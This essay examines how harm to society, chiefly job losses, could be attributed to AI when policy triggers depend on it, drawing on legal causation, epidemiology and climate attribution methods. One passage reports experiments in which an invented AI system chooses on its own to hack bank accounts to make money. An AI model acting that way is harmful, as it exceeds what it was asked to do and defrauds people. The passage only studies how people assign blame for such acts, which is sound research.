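# Attributing Societal Harms to AI When Harm Levels Trigger Policy

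## What is a harm trigger, and why does it depend on attribution?

A harm trigger is a rule that starts a pre-agreed response once a measured harm passes a set level. Governments already use such rules for harms unrelated to AI. When drought strikes Malawi, the government's main cash-transfer programme can add households. According to ResilienceLinks' *Technical Analysis to Inform the Trigger Design for Adaptive Safety Nets*, the government agreed on transparent triggers beforehand, tied financing to them and identified vulnerable households early so that it could act soon after the shock. In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high.

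In 2026, members of the US Congress and two leading AI companies proposed rules of this kind for harm from AI, mostly job losses. The proposed responses include longer unemployment benefits, cash payments, and a tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment.

These proposals face a difficulty that Malawi's programme mostly avoids. To help a hungry household, officials need to know that the rains failed, but not why. Unemployment, epidemics and deaths in war all have many causes and long predate AI, so a rule that responds to AI's part in them depends on knowing how large that part is. This requires attribution, which means showing how much of a harm, or of its probability, is due to a particular cause.

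### The parts of a trigger

A harm trigger has a measure, a threshold, a decision-maker and a response. It may also have a causal condition, and much of the argument over AI is about whether it should have one.

The measure is the quantity being tracked, and the threshold is the level at which the trigger fires. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a simple example, a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, rather than the current standard of up to 26, once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. The measure is the unemployment rate, the threshold is 8.5%, and the response is the longer benefit period.

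A trigger can also scale a policy with the level of harm. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill that three US House Democrats introduced in August, would tax large AI companies to fund public job creation. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that while unemployment is 5% or less, a company would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens it sells (tokens are the small units of text or data that a model processes) or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise as unemployment rises.

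A causal condition requires someone to show that AI is responsible for the harm, or for a stated amount of it. The sponsors of both bills present them as protection against AI, but as Blake and Osmonbekov describe the triggers, neither has a causal condition. Both would respond to a recession that began with a banking crisis just as they would to mass automation. A parametric trigger is a rule that fires on a measured quantity alone, without any finding about cause.

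A law can leave the question of cause out of its trigger and still raise it elsewhere. According to Representative Casar in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the tax on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be paid by the company deploying the model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A tax official would still have to judge what the company was using the model for.

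The decision-maker is whoever declares that the trigger has been met. This job is close to clerical when the trigger depends only on an official statistic. But if the trigger requires that AI caused the harm, the decision-maker has to choose among experts who disagree, and the choice can be worth billions to an affected party.

The economic policy framework from Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, falls between these designs. Anthropic wants responses to match the severity of "AI-driven" disruption, and it sorts them into three tiers by the unemployment rate, which it calls the primary trigger. It chose the rate because it is widely understood, regularly measured and directly reflects the labour market's health. But the rate counts people who are out of work for any reason, so it doesn't show how much of the disruption AI caused. Most of the proposals so far have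 the same mismatch between their purpose and their main measure.

### Capability triggers

Earlier debate about triggers in AI policy focused largely on what AI systems can do. A capability trigger starts a response once tests show that a system can do something dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must delay deployment or further development until protections Y are in place.

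Karnofsky's extended example of a "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. A developer that can't do these things should neither deploy nor store the model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar voluntary frameworks by the time Karnofsky wrote.

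The main attraction of a capability trigger is that it can take effect before the harm occurs. A rule that takes effect only after people have died is of little use against an engineered epidemic. Karnofsky also saw a political advantage, because people can sign up to an if-then commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Both someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can support the commitment, since the first expects real protections next year and the second expects to do little more than some testing.

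The testing is hard, though, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to produce a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Evaluators instead use substitutes, which range from laboratory work with harmless materials to written questions about biology and chemistry. A model may do badly on these because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, or do well because it memorised similar problems in training. Karnofsky's partial remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that a model is close to the tripwire, before they show that it has crossed it. Even a perfect test would establish only that a model has the ability. The claim that this ability will lead to deaths would still be a forecast, and Karnofsky presented his own account of the weapons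 risk as a hypothesis.

Harm triggers don't require such a forecast. People who think fears about AI are overblown can still see when unemployment reaches 8.5%, and may well agree that the unemployed should then get more help. This is the best argument for harm triggers, and it is plausible, but the record in Congress only partly supports it. The sponsors of the two trigger bills are all Democrats. One of the bipartisan bills that Osmonbekov lists would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, and another would subsidise training. Bipartisan support so far extends to counting the harm and preparing workers for it, but not to an automatic response.

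The argument against a harm trigger is that the harm has to happen before policy responds. A late unemployment payment still does some good, unlike a late response to a pandemic. OpenAI now makes a similar argument about frontier AI generally. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory regulation based on capabilities, with shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In his view, the greater risk now lies in "waiting too long" to take a first step.

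### OpenAI's adaptive safety nets

OpenAI has proposed a harm trigger for jobs. It published a paper of policy ideas in April 2026, and its own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes "adaptive safety nets". Governments would first get existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance working properly. They would then define a package of cash, training and wage insurance that expands automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have had to take a worse-paid job. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) adds that legislators would not have to pass a new law each time, and that the extra benefits would wind down as the labour market recovered.

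Of the parts listed, the proposal has a response and, in the words "AI-driven", the beginnings of a causal condition. The summary does not supply the others. Brandy Mitchell objected most directly, arguing in *Policy Analysis* that OpenAI does not specify who defines the displacement metrics, sets the thresholds or controls the measurement, so whoever ends up controlling the data could keep the safety net from ever being triggered. In Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a university librarian also asks who decides, and worries that measurement may not keep pace with the disruption.

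OpenAI can partly defend these omissions. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine them. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses. A discussion paper doesn't need a statistical annex, but this one leaves out the details on which the parties' interests diverge. A company that might owe money when a statutory threshold is crossed has a strong interest in where that threshold is set. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on technology, complained to Goldman (2026) of the gap between naming solutions and building real mechanisms. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former director at the European Commission, objects that the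 companies with most to gain from AI would be helping to design the rules that govern it.

Other critics would rather help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* urges Congress to expand programmes for all workers, including those who cannot prove that AI took their jobs. Mitchell goes further and wants a permanent floor of income, housing and healthcare, with no trigger. Under either policy, laid-off workers would not have to prove what caused their job loss, but neither policy would determine how much a government should charge AI companies or when it should slow them down.

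### Counterfactuals, detection and attribution

Saying that AI caused some unemployment means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. For example, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine a scenario in which AI leaves the unemployment rate one percentage point higher than it otherwise would be. This increase is relative to a world without AI, though it is easy to misread as a change since last year. If unemployment stays at 4% all year but would have fallen to 3.5% without AI, then AI has added half a point even though the rate has not changed.

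In Karnofsky's impossible weapons experiment, the control group provided the counterfactual. A national economy has no control group, so analysts have to construct a counterfactual from models, past recessions or comparisons between occupations, and different analysts do this in different ways.

Detection means showing that a harm has risen above its normal level. It is easier than attribution and can succeed while the cause is still unsettled. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a recent case. In 2026, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings had fallen further in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning those whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do or is used for. But the decline began in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, and Iscenko and Millet argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

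A hypothetical example shows how such a disagreement affects a trigger. A country has a labour force of 100 million people. Over one year, unemployment rises from 4% to 7%, which puts three million more people out of work. The government has promised special income support if AI accounts for at least 1.5 percentage points of any rise, so it asks three analysts how much of this rise AI caused.

| Analyst | Points due to AI | Unemployment rate without AI | People out of work because of AI | Does the trigger fire? |
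|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 6.7% | 300,000 | No |
| B | 1.0 | 6.0% | 1,000,000 | No |
| C | 2.0 | 5.0% | 2,000,000 | Yes |

All three analysts accept the official figures. They disagree about the third column, whose values nobody can observe. Analyst A believes a credit squeeze would have pushed unemployment to 6.7% anyway, while analyst C thinks unemployment would have stopped at 5%.

If B is right and the government follows C, the trigger fires when it should not, which is a false alarm. If C is right and the government follows A, the result is a miss, in which two million people have lost work to AI and the support promised for that event never starts. The government will not find out afterwards which of these happened, at least not the way a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained.

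It could try to combine the estimates. Their average is 1.1 points and their median is 1, so neither reaches the 1.5-point trigger. If the legislature had set the trigger at 1 point, both would have met it. The outcome therefore depends as much on a threshold chosen years earlier, perhaps because it sounded prudent, as on the economic estimates.

Dropping the causal condition avoids this dispute. A trigger set at 6.5% unemployment would fire whichever analyst was right, but it would also fire in a year when nobody had lost a job to AI. It could also fail to fire when AI had done serious harm. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI raises the unemployment rate by 2 points and lowers the labour force participation rate by 4 points, because many people stop looking for work and official statistics no longer count them as unemployed. The number of people in work would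 be 6% lower than otherwise, but unemployment starting at 4% would reach only 6%, below the 6.5% trigger and well below the 8.5% threshold in the Senate bill.

### Speed against credibility

Attribution improves with time, because statistical agencies revise their first figures and rival explanations become testable. For example, if interest rates fall and the lost jobs do not come back, the credit squeeze looks like a weaker explanation for the losses. A year or two of such evidence might bring A and C much closer together.

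People who have lost their jobs can't wait that long. Unemployment benefits currently last up to 26 weeks as standard. If an extension required a finding about AI that took nine months, the first workers laid off would go three months without benefits before the extension began. Triggers with no causal condition are already slow, and adding one would delay them further. Anthropic notes that the Extended Benefits programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of the programme. It also finds that official statistics do not yet track AI's effects on work as quickly or in as much detail as is needed now.

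Acting on the earliest estimate creates a different problem, because later data may contradict it. Suppose C reports first, and the government starts a levy on AI companies based on those 2 points. Eight months later, better data support B's figure. The companies ask for their money back and bring legal challenges against the next estimate, even though it may be correct. If A reports first, the error is in the opposite direction, and unemployed people later learn that the government turned them away by mistake.

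Governments can do some of the work before the shock. Malawi's government arranged funding and identified households ahead of the drought, and Anthropic wants a small government unit in place to track AI sector by sector and flag early signals. A government could also choose the method for estimating the counterfactual in advance, then apply it to the new data. A, B and C would still disagree, but they would have to argue about the method before they knew which answer it would give.

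## What does it mean to say that AI caused part of a harm?

Analysts A, B and C disagreed about how many people AI had put out of work, but all three defined AI's effect by comparing what happened with a counterfactual. This usual approach works poorly when causes overlap. Lawyers and epidemiologists have worked on overlapping causes for decades, and most of their results apply to AI.

### The but-for test and its repairs

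British and American courts mostly use the but-for test to decide whether one thing in fact caused another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test is whether the victim would have suffered the same harm without the defendant's action. If she would have, the action did not cause the harm.

The answer can be hard to prove. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. It is hard to establish whether anyone would have thought to use the life preserver, and thrown it in time and far enough. The same difficulty arises if a hospital's AI system overlooks a tumour, because the family must show that a radiologist would have found it early enough to treat. Legal presumptions of causation are one way to deal with this difficulty.

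The test also fails in principle when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing either fire would not have saved the house, so by the but-for test neither caused the loss, a result courts find absurd. The same problem arises with AI when an attacker gets the same complete instructions from two chatbots. Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have changed nothing.

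One repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the law professor Richard Wright developed. It starts with a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, such as the first fire, dry timber and no rain. A condition in that set counts as a cause if the others would not have been enough without it. Both fires pass this test. If the first fire had burned the house down before the second arrived, only the first would pass, because the second could not have contributed to the damage.

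Another repair is to ask whether the defendant made a material contribution, meaning more than a trivial one. In the British case *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had breathed silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had materially contributed to his lung disease. American courts have used a similar "substantial factor" test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls circular and vague. That test gives the right answer for the two fires mainly because it lets judges follow their intuitions.

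The choice of test can decide who pays. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned businesses that had lost income in the COVID-19 lockdowns. Some of their policies covered losses from disease within a certain distance of the business, and insurers argued that infections elsewhere would have led to a lockdown anyway. The court rejected this argument and treated every infection up to the date of the restrictions as an equally effective cause of them. It compared the infections to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough.

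In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a long-time drug user had died after a binge that included heroin from the defendant, and prosecutors had shown only that the heroin contributed to his death. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously required but-for causation, at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself. A law that gives income support to people whose job losses AI "contributed to" would therefore cover many more people than a law that requires AI to have been a but-for cause.

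### From single cases to shares

A harm trigger usually concerns thousands of cases, so it needs a quantity rather than the yes-or-no answer a court needs. This quantity, the attributable share, is 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the harm with the cause present and p₀ is the probability without it. Suppose a company's yearly chance of a serious data breach is 5% with AI coding tools and 2% without them. The attributable share is then 1 − 2/5, or 60%. Climate scientists apply the same formula to heatwaves and floods.

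Epidemiologists call p₁/p₀ the relative risk (RR). The share equals 1 − 1/RR, so it is exactly half when RR is 2. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, since it seems to make the cause "more probable than not".

This share describes only those exposed to the cause. For a whole population, including people who were never exposed, the usual formula is one that Morton Levin published in 1953 and applied to smoking and lung cancer:

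population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the exposed proportion of the population. Suppose there are 100,000 call-centre workers, 30% of them at firms that use AI to answer calls. Over a year, these firms lay off 6% of their workers, and other firms lay off 4%. The relative risk is 1.5, so the fraction is 0.15/1.15, or 13%. A head count gives the same result. The AI-using firms lay off 1,800 people and the others 2,800, for a total of 4,600. At a 4% rate everywhere there would have been 4,000 layoffs, so AI accounts for 600 of the 4,600.

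That calculation assumes that the two groups of firms would have had the same layoff rate without AI. Firms in financial trouble may be quicker to adopt AI and would have cut jobs anyway, which statisticians call confounding. In *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) work through an invented population in which 45% of people have high blood pressure, which accounts for 20% of the cases of a disease. People with high blood pressure are also less active, and inactivity raises the risk too. Putting the raw relative risk of 1.83 into Levin's formula gives 27%. Using the correct causal figure of 1.5 gives 18.4%, which is still too low, because people with high blood pressure would have had a higher risk than everyone else even without it.

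A formula from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen avoids this error by starting from the people who have the disease. In the example, 60% of them have high blood pressure, and (RR − 1)/RR is one third. Multiplying the two gives the correct 20%. For job losses, this would mean finding out what share of the laid-off workers came from AI-using firms, as well as how common such firms are. It would also still require the causal relative risk, which is the hardest number to get.

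The attributable fraction also depends on how exposure is defined. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that a broader definition raises the fraction as long as the newly included people have a higher risk than those still excluded. In her extreme example, being over 15 "accounts for" 100% of breast cancer. A government that wanted a high figure for AI could count every worker whose employer has a chatbot subscription as exposed.

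### The probability that AI was necessary

A relative risk describes groups, but a laid-off worker or a hacked company wants to know about a single case. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined the probability of necessity, which answers their question. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. In symbols, it is P(Y₀ = false | X = true, Y = true), where X is the cause, Y is the harm, and Y₀ is whether the same person or company would have been harmed without X.

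Tian and Pearl show that this probability equals 1 − 1/RR if there is no confounding and the cause never prevents the harm in anyone. AI often breaks the second condition. Coding tools, for example, introduce some security flaws and catch others. Suppose 1,000 companies use such tools and 50 suffer breaches, but only 20 would have without AI. If the tools prevented nothing, those 20 are among the 50 and AI caused the other 30, which gives a probability of necessity of 60%. If the tools prevented 10 of the original 20 breaches, they must have caused 40 of the 50, or 80%. If they prevented all 20, they caused all 50. The totals are the same in each case, so 60% is only a lower bound.

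The gap is widest for systems that reduce harm overall. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, 1 − p₀/p₁ is negative, yet a driverless car can still cause a crash that any human would have avoided. A trigger based on the number of AI incidents could then be met while total road deaths are falling, even if both counts are accurate.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends this work to cases where chance remains even when all the circumstances are fixed. This suits language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. One result covers causes that never lower anyone's probability of harm, which is a weaker condition than never preventing harm. Even for these causes, the data usually determine only a range for the probability of necessity.

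### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Many harms can't be divided among their causes into shares that add up to 100%. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to catch cheating in an English exam for UK immigrants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result was invalidated, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas based on the results. When an honest candidate lost a visa this way, the software's false flag and the reviewers' mistake were both necessary for the harm, so each accounts for 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%.

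The same thing happens with job losses. Suppose a country has 100 layoffs, of which AI alone caused 10 and a credit squeeze alone caused 50. The other 40 required both, because the firms had AI that could do the work but would have kept their staff if credit had been cheap. Without AI there would have been 50 layoffs, so AI's share is 50%. Without the squeeze there would have been 10, so the squeeze's share is 90%. Both figures are correct, even though they total 140%. The shares can also total less than 100%. If either cause would have been enough for every layoff, removing just one would prevent none of them, so both shares are zero, as with the two fires.

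Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, discuss lung cancer in smokers who had also worked with asbestos. If each responsible party paid its full attributable share, a victim could receive more than the total loss. Greenland and Robins propose charging each party for the cases it caused alone, plus an agreed proportion of the joint cases. An even split would make AI answerable for 30 of the 100 layoffs, made up of the 10 it caused alone and half of the 40 joint ones. Other proportions would give anywhere from 10 to 50. They regard the proportion as a legal question, which no further data can settle. A legislature planning a levy on AI companies would therefore have to set the proportion in the law.

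### Harms that AI brings forward

Greenland and Robins also warn against reading an attributable share as the share of cases in which the cause played a part. They imagine 24 cases of leukaemia over 20 years among soldiers exposed to a nuclear test, where 18 would have been expected without it. The excess is 6 out of 24, or 25%. The radiation may have given six soldiers a leukaemia they would never have had and done nothing to the other 18. Or it may have made every case arrive five years early, harming all 24 soldiers and bringing six of the cases inside the 20-year window. Both accounts fit the data, and a larger study would not distinguish them without strong assumptions about the biology.

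AI may well bring forward job losses that would have happened anyway. A bank that planned to close a call centre in 2029 might close it in 2027 because AI can now take the calls. At the end of 2027, all of these layoffs count as caused by AI, but at the end of 2030 the excess is zero, even though the staff lost two years' wages. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the years of life lost, which analysts can estimate if they have a good comparison group. The equivalent for a jobs trigger would be months of work lost, which would be a better guide to how much income support people need than a count of layoffs on a fixed date.

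### Which world without AI?

All of these formulas need a value for p₀, and with AI it is often unclear which counterfactual p₀ should describe. Medical researchers face a similar problem. Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that testing a drug against a placebo measures a different effect from testing it against an existing drug. The problem is milder in a drug trial because the researchers choose the comparison beforehand.

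Suppose criminals defraud 1,000 households in a city in one year, using AI in many of the cases. Suppose also that everyone agrees on what would have happened in each of four alternative worlds.

| Counterfactual | Frauds | Share due to the cause removed |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals have no AI, but banks keep theirs | 400 | 60% |
| Nobody has AI, including banks that use it to block fraud | 900 | 10% |
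| AI stays as it was two years earlier | 700 | 30% |
| A rival's model replaces company X's | 950 | 5% |

None of these percentages is the single correct share due to AI. Levine argues that a share can guide prevention only if someone can name an intervention that would bring about the counterfactual, and the table shows why. A pause on new models two years ago would have left existing ones in use, so the case for it rests on the 30%. The 60% is the relevant share for a rule that would have kept criminals from using AI without affecting banks. It makes sense to choose the response first, and then the counterfactual that matches it.

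Company X would prefer the 5% figure, and its rivals could make the same calculation. If four similar companies each have a share of 5%, their shares add up to 20%, although criminals' use of AI accounts for 60% of the frauds. Because each company's model is a substitute for the others, this is again a case of two fires, and the reasoning in the COVID-19 insurance case would fit it better than the but-for test. A similar gap can develop over time. Hoffmann recommends that tests for misuse focus on what a model adds to the means people already have. This is reasonable for a single release, but if evaluators count last year's model among the existing means, every release may add little while the total effect grows large.

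### Few people are unaffected

Even when analysts agree on a counterfactual, they still need a comparison group. The standard methods assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome. Höfler gives influenza as an example where this assumption fails, since vaccinating some people protects others. The effects of AI exposure spread to other people through markets in much the same way.

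Suppose AI raises unemployment among customer-service workers by 3 percentage points. Some of those who lose their jobs apply for work in shops, which raises unemployment among shop workers by 1 point. An analyst who uses shop workers as the unaffected group will subtract their 1 point from the 3 and conclude that AI added 2 points in customer service and nothing in shops, which understates both effects. The error can even reverse the sign of the estimate. If firms with AI take customers from firms without it, the layoffs happen at the firms without it, and AI appears to protect jobs.

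AI services reach most of the world at once, unlike technologies that spread slowly enough to leave whole regions untouched for years. Analysts can still measure the difference between more and less exposed groups, but to turn that difference into a national total, they have to assume how AI affected the less exposed group.

### Tool, contributor or agent

AI also plays different roles in different harms. It is a tool when hackers use a chatbot to write phishing messages, and a contributor when careless reviewers miss its errors, as in the English exam. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, may choose the harmful act itself. The role matters in law because under Anglo-American common law, a later person's free and highly culpable act usually breaks the chain of causation back to an earlier one. A developer can use this rule to argue that a malicious user caused the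 harm. But the rule was made for human actors and fits badly when an AI agent made the last free choice.

Ordinary people's judgments of such cases also matter, since juries and voters will help decide many of them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the outcome. In the first experiment's story, a user told an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average rating of 80 and the user 42.

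The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had decided what.

| Version of the story | AI's causal rating | User's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack accounts | 62 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

Where the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the losses about as likely without the user as without the AI, but they still considered the user much more of a cause. They were therefore not simply applying the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado think that people look for whoever acted intentionally and without outside control. The average causal ratings in every version add up to more than 100, so participants were not dividing a fixed total among the parties.

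In the third experiment, the roles were swapped, so an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack accounts. Participants rated the person above 90 and the AI below 30. An AI that made the same decision had been rated 80, so people held the human more responsible for it. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants rated the developer about as highly as the AI that did the hacking, and they lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

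These judgements concern one invented crime with undisputed facts, and people might answer differently about a layoff or an epidemic. Still, the fifth experiment gives a reason not to let a panel decide by general impression whether a trigger's causal condition is met. Carro and Lagnado retold the story in which the user only asks for money, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's actions were the same as before, but the user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25.

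## How do climate scientists attribute an event within days, and can the method be copied?

After a flood or a heatwave, people ask whether climate change was to blame. Clair Barnes, a statistician at Imperial College London, told Sabillo (2025), in *How science links extreme weather disasters*, that peer-reviewed studies used to come out after everyone had forgotten the event or made up their minds about it. World Weather Attribution (WWA), the research group Barnes works with, formed in 2014 to answer sooner, and it publishes within days or weeks. A harm trigger with a causal condition would need findings about AI at a similar speed.

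WWA usually reports a probability ratio, which is equivalent to relative risk in epidemiology. It is the yearly chance of an event at least as severe as the one that happened, divided by what that chance would have been without human emissions. Suppose a river flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 20 today and would have had 1 in 100 without warming. The probability ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5, and the attributable share is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. On average, five such floods would occur per century instead of one, so warming accounts for four of the five. This does not mean that warming supplied 80% of the water in any of them.

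### Choosing and defining the event

*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out eight steps, the first of which is close to a harm trigger. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) reports that an event qualified for study if it killed at least 100 people, or affected at least a million people or half the population. According to World Weather Attribution's *FAQs*, a core team meets weekly to discuss the candidates and checks whether it has the data, the staff and local researchers to help. The team deliberately ignores whether it expects to find that climate change influenced the event. Its members argue in Carbon Brief's *Lessons learned from five years of extreme weather rapid attribution* that a finding of no influence is just as useful.

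Even fair selection leaves a bias, because events that warming has made rarer seldom happen and so are seldom studied. For example, England no longer has the occasional spring floods from melting snow that it once did, most famously in 1947, so nobody does attribution studies of them. Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of 'extreme weather attribution'* reports that climate change made three-quarters of the extremes in published studies more likely or more severe. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues warn against treating such a tally as a measure of how warming affects extremes in general. A list of AI incidents has the same bias because it leaves out the frauds and crashes that AI prevented.

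The team then summarizes the event as a single number, such as the highest three-day rainfall of the year along a stretch of coast. The choice of number can greatly change the result. For the European heatwave of 2003, averaging the temperature over the whole continent and the whole summer gives a higher probability ratio than taking the hottest ten days in the few places where the heat did the most harm. Averaging over a large area smooths out natural variation but leaves the trend, so an analyst who wanted a higher ratio could get one by choosing a larger area.

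WWA answers this objection by defining the event according to what hurt people, writing down its reasons and consulting local experts. In a study of the 2015 drought in Ethiopia, local experts persuaded the team to move the northern edge of the study area one degree south, away from the influence of the Red Sea. Analysts who follow these rules still have some discretion, but less than they would otherwise.

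### From a trend to a cause

The team next estimates the observed trend, using at least 50 years of records and preferably more than 100. Even a century contains few extreme events, so the team fits a statistical curve to the highest value of each year and lets the curve move with global average temperature. For heat, they assume that the whole curve shifts upwards without changing shape. They then calculate the chance of the event at today's global temperature and at the temperature of about 1900. For the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016, records from 19 weather stations gave a probability ratio of 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.8.

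Finding a trend like this is only detection, because greenhouse gases are not the only influence on weather. Windstorms over land in Europe have weakened, apparently because the land surface has become rougher. In India, the hottest afternoon of the year shows no warming trend, because air pollution and irrigation have offset the effect of greenhouse gases. To separate such causes, scientists need climate models, which use physics to calculate how the atmosphere would behave at any chosen level of greenhouse gases.

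The team tests each model before using it. The model's grid must be fine enough to represent the event, its extremes must statistically match observations, and those extremes should arise from the right kind of weather. About half the models fail for small-scale extremes. One family of models produced desert temperatures well above 70°C, and a large group seemed unable to produce more than 200 to 300 millimetres of rain in a day. If fewer than two models pass, the team does not consider the attribution robust.

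The method is arguably weak for some of the most destructive weather. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues concede that hurricanes, tornadoes and hail lack standard event definitions and often lack long records. They also concede that a model can pass every test and still respond wrongly to greenhouse gases, which is hard to check. They therefore use several models, and if none is good enough, they abandon the study or publish only the observed trend.

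With the surviving models, the team compares today's climate with one without human emissions and works out how often the event occurs in each. In one large set of simulations, heavy winter rain of the kind that storm Desmond brought to northern Britain in December 2015 was a 1-in-5-year event, compared with 1 in 10 years without climate change. The probability ratio is therefore 2, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.5. The attributable share is 50%, but it could be from 23% to 71%, so a court that required "more probable than not" would get no clear answer.

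The share is most sensitive to the ratio when the ratio is low. Doubling the ratio from 1 to 2 raises the share from zero to 50%, whereas doubling it from 10 to 20 raises the share only from 90% to 95%. Heatwaves often have very high ratios, but the invented call centres in the previous section had a ratio of 1.5. If AI's real effects on jobs are about that size, modest errors in the ratio will produce large errors in the share.

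### Combining and publishing the results

If the model results and the observations agree, the team averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the models' results differ by more than chance would explain, the team widens the interval. If the models contradict the observations, the team gives no figure. This was the case for storm Friederike, which hit Europe in January 2018, because winds that strong had become much rarer in the records but slightly more common in the models.

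The protocol allows four conclusions, and Philip and colleagues give a real case of each.

| Event | Probability ratio (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain, Louisiana, 2016 | 2.8 (1.7 to 3.8) | Climate change made it more likely |
| Cold wave, Peru, 2013 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.21) | Climate change made it less likely |
| Drought, Ethiopia, 2015 | between 0.3 and 5 | No change attributable to climate change |
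| Heatwave, Mediterranean, 2017 | none given | Current tools cannot settle it |

The interval for the Ethiopian result extends up to 5, the ratio that gave a share of 80% in the flood example. World Weather Attribution's *Methods* page cautions that a result without statistical significance is not evidence that climate change had no influence. An official who read "no attributable change" as "no effect" could reject a claim only because the records were noisy.

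The team also reviews how exposed and how vulnerable people were, mostly without quantifying either. For the São Paulo drought of 2014–15, it found no trend towards lower rainfall, but the city's population had grown by about 20% in 20 years, water use per person had risen even faster, and the supply system had not kept up. Finally, the team publishes a full report that other scientists can reproduce, and shorter versions for officials and journalists. WWA now avoids the phrase "at least", because journalists tended to drop it and report the bottom of the interval as the best estimate.

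### Trusting a result before anyone has reviewed it

Journals take months or years to review a study, so WWA had them review its method instead. Reviewers can examine the method's assumptions before any particular disaster, government or company is involved. When a flood happens, the team has fewer choices left to make, and outsiders can check whether it followed its own rules. WWA also submits improvements to the method for peer review. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current procedure for combining results, which was developed over eight years.

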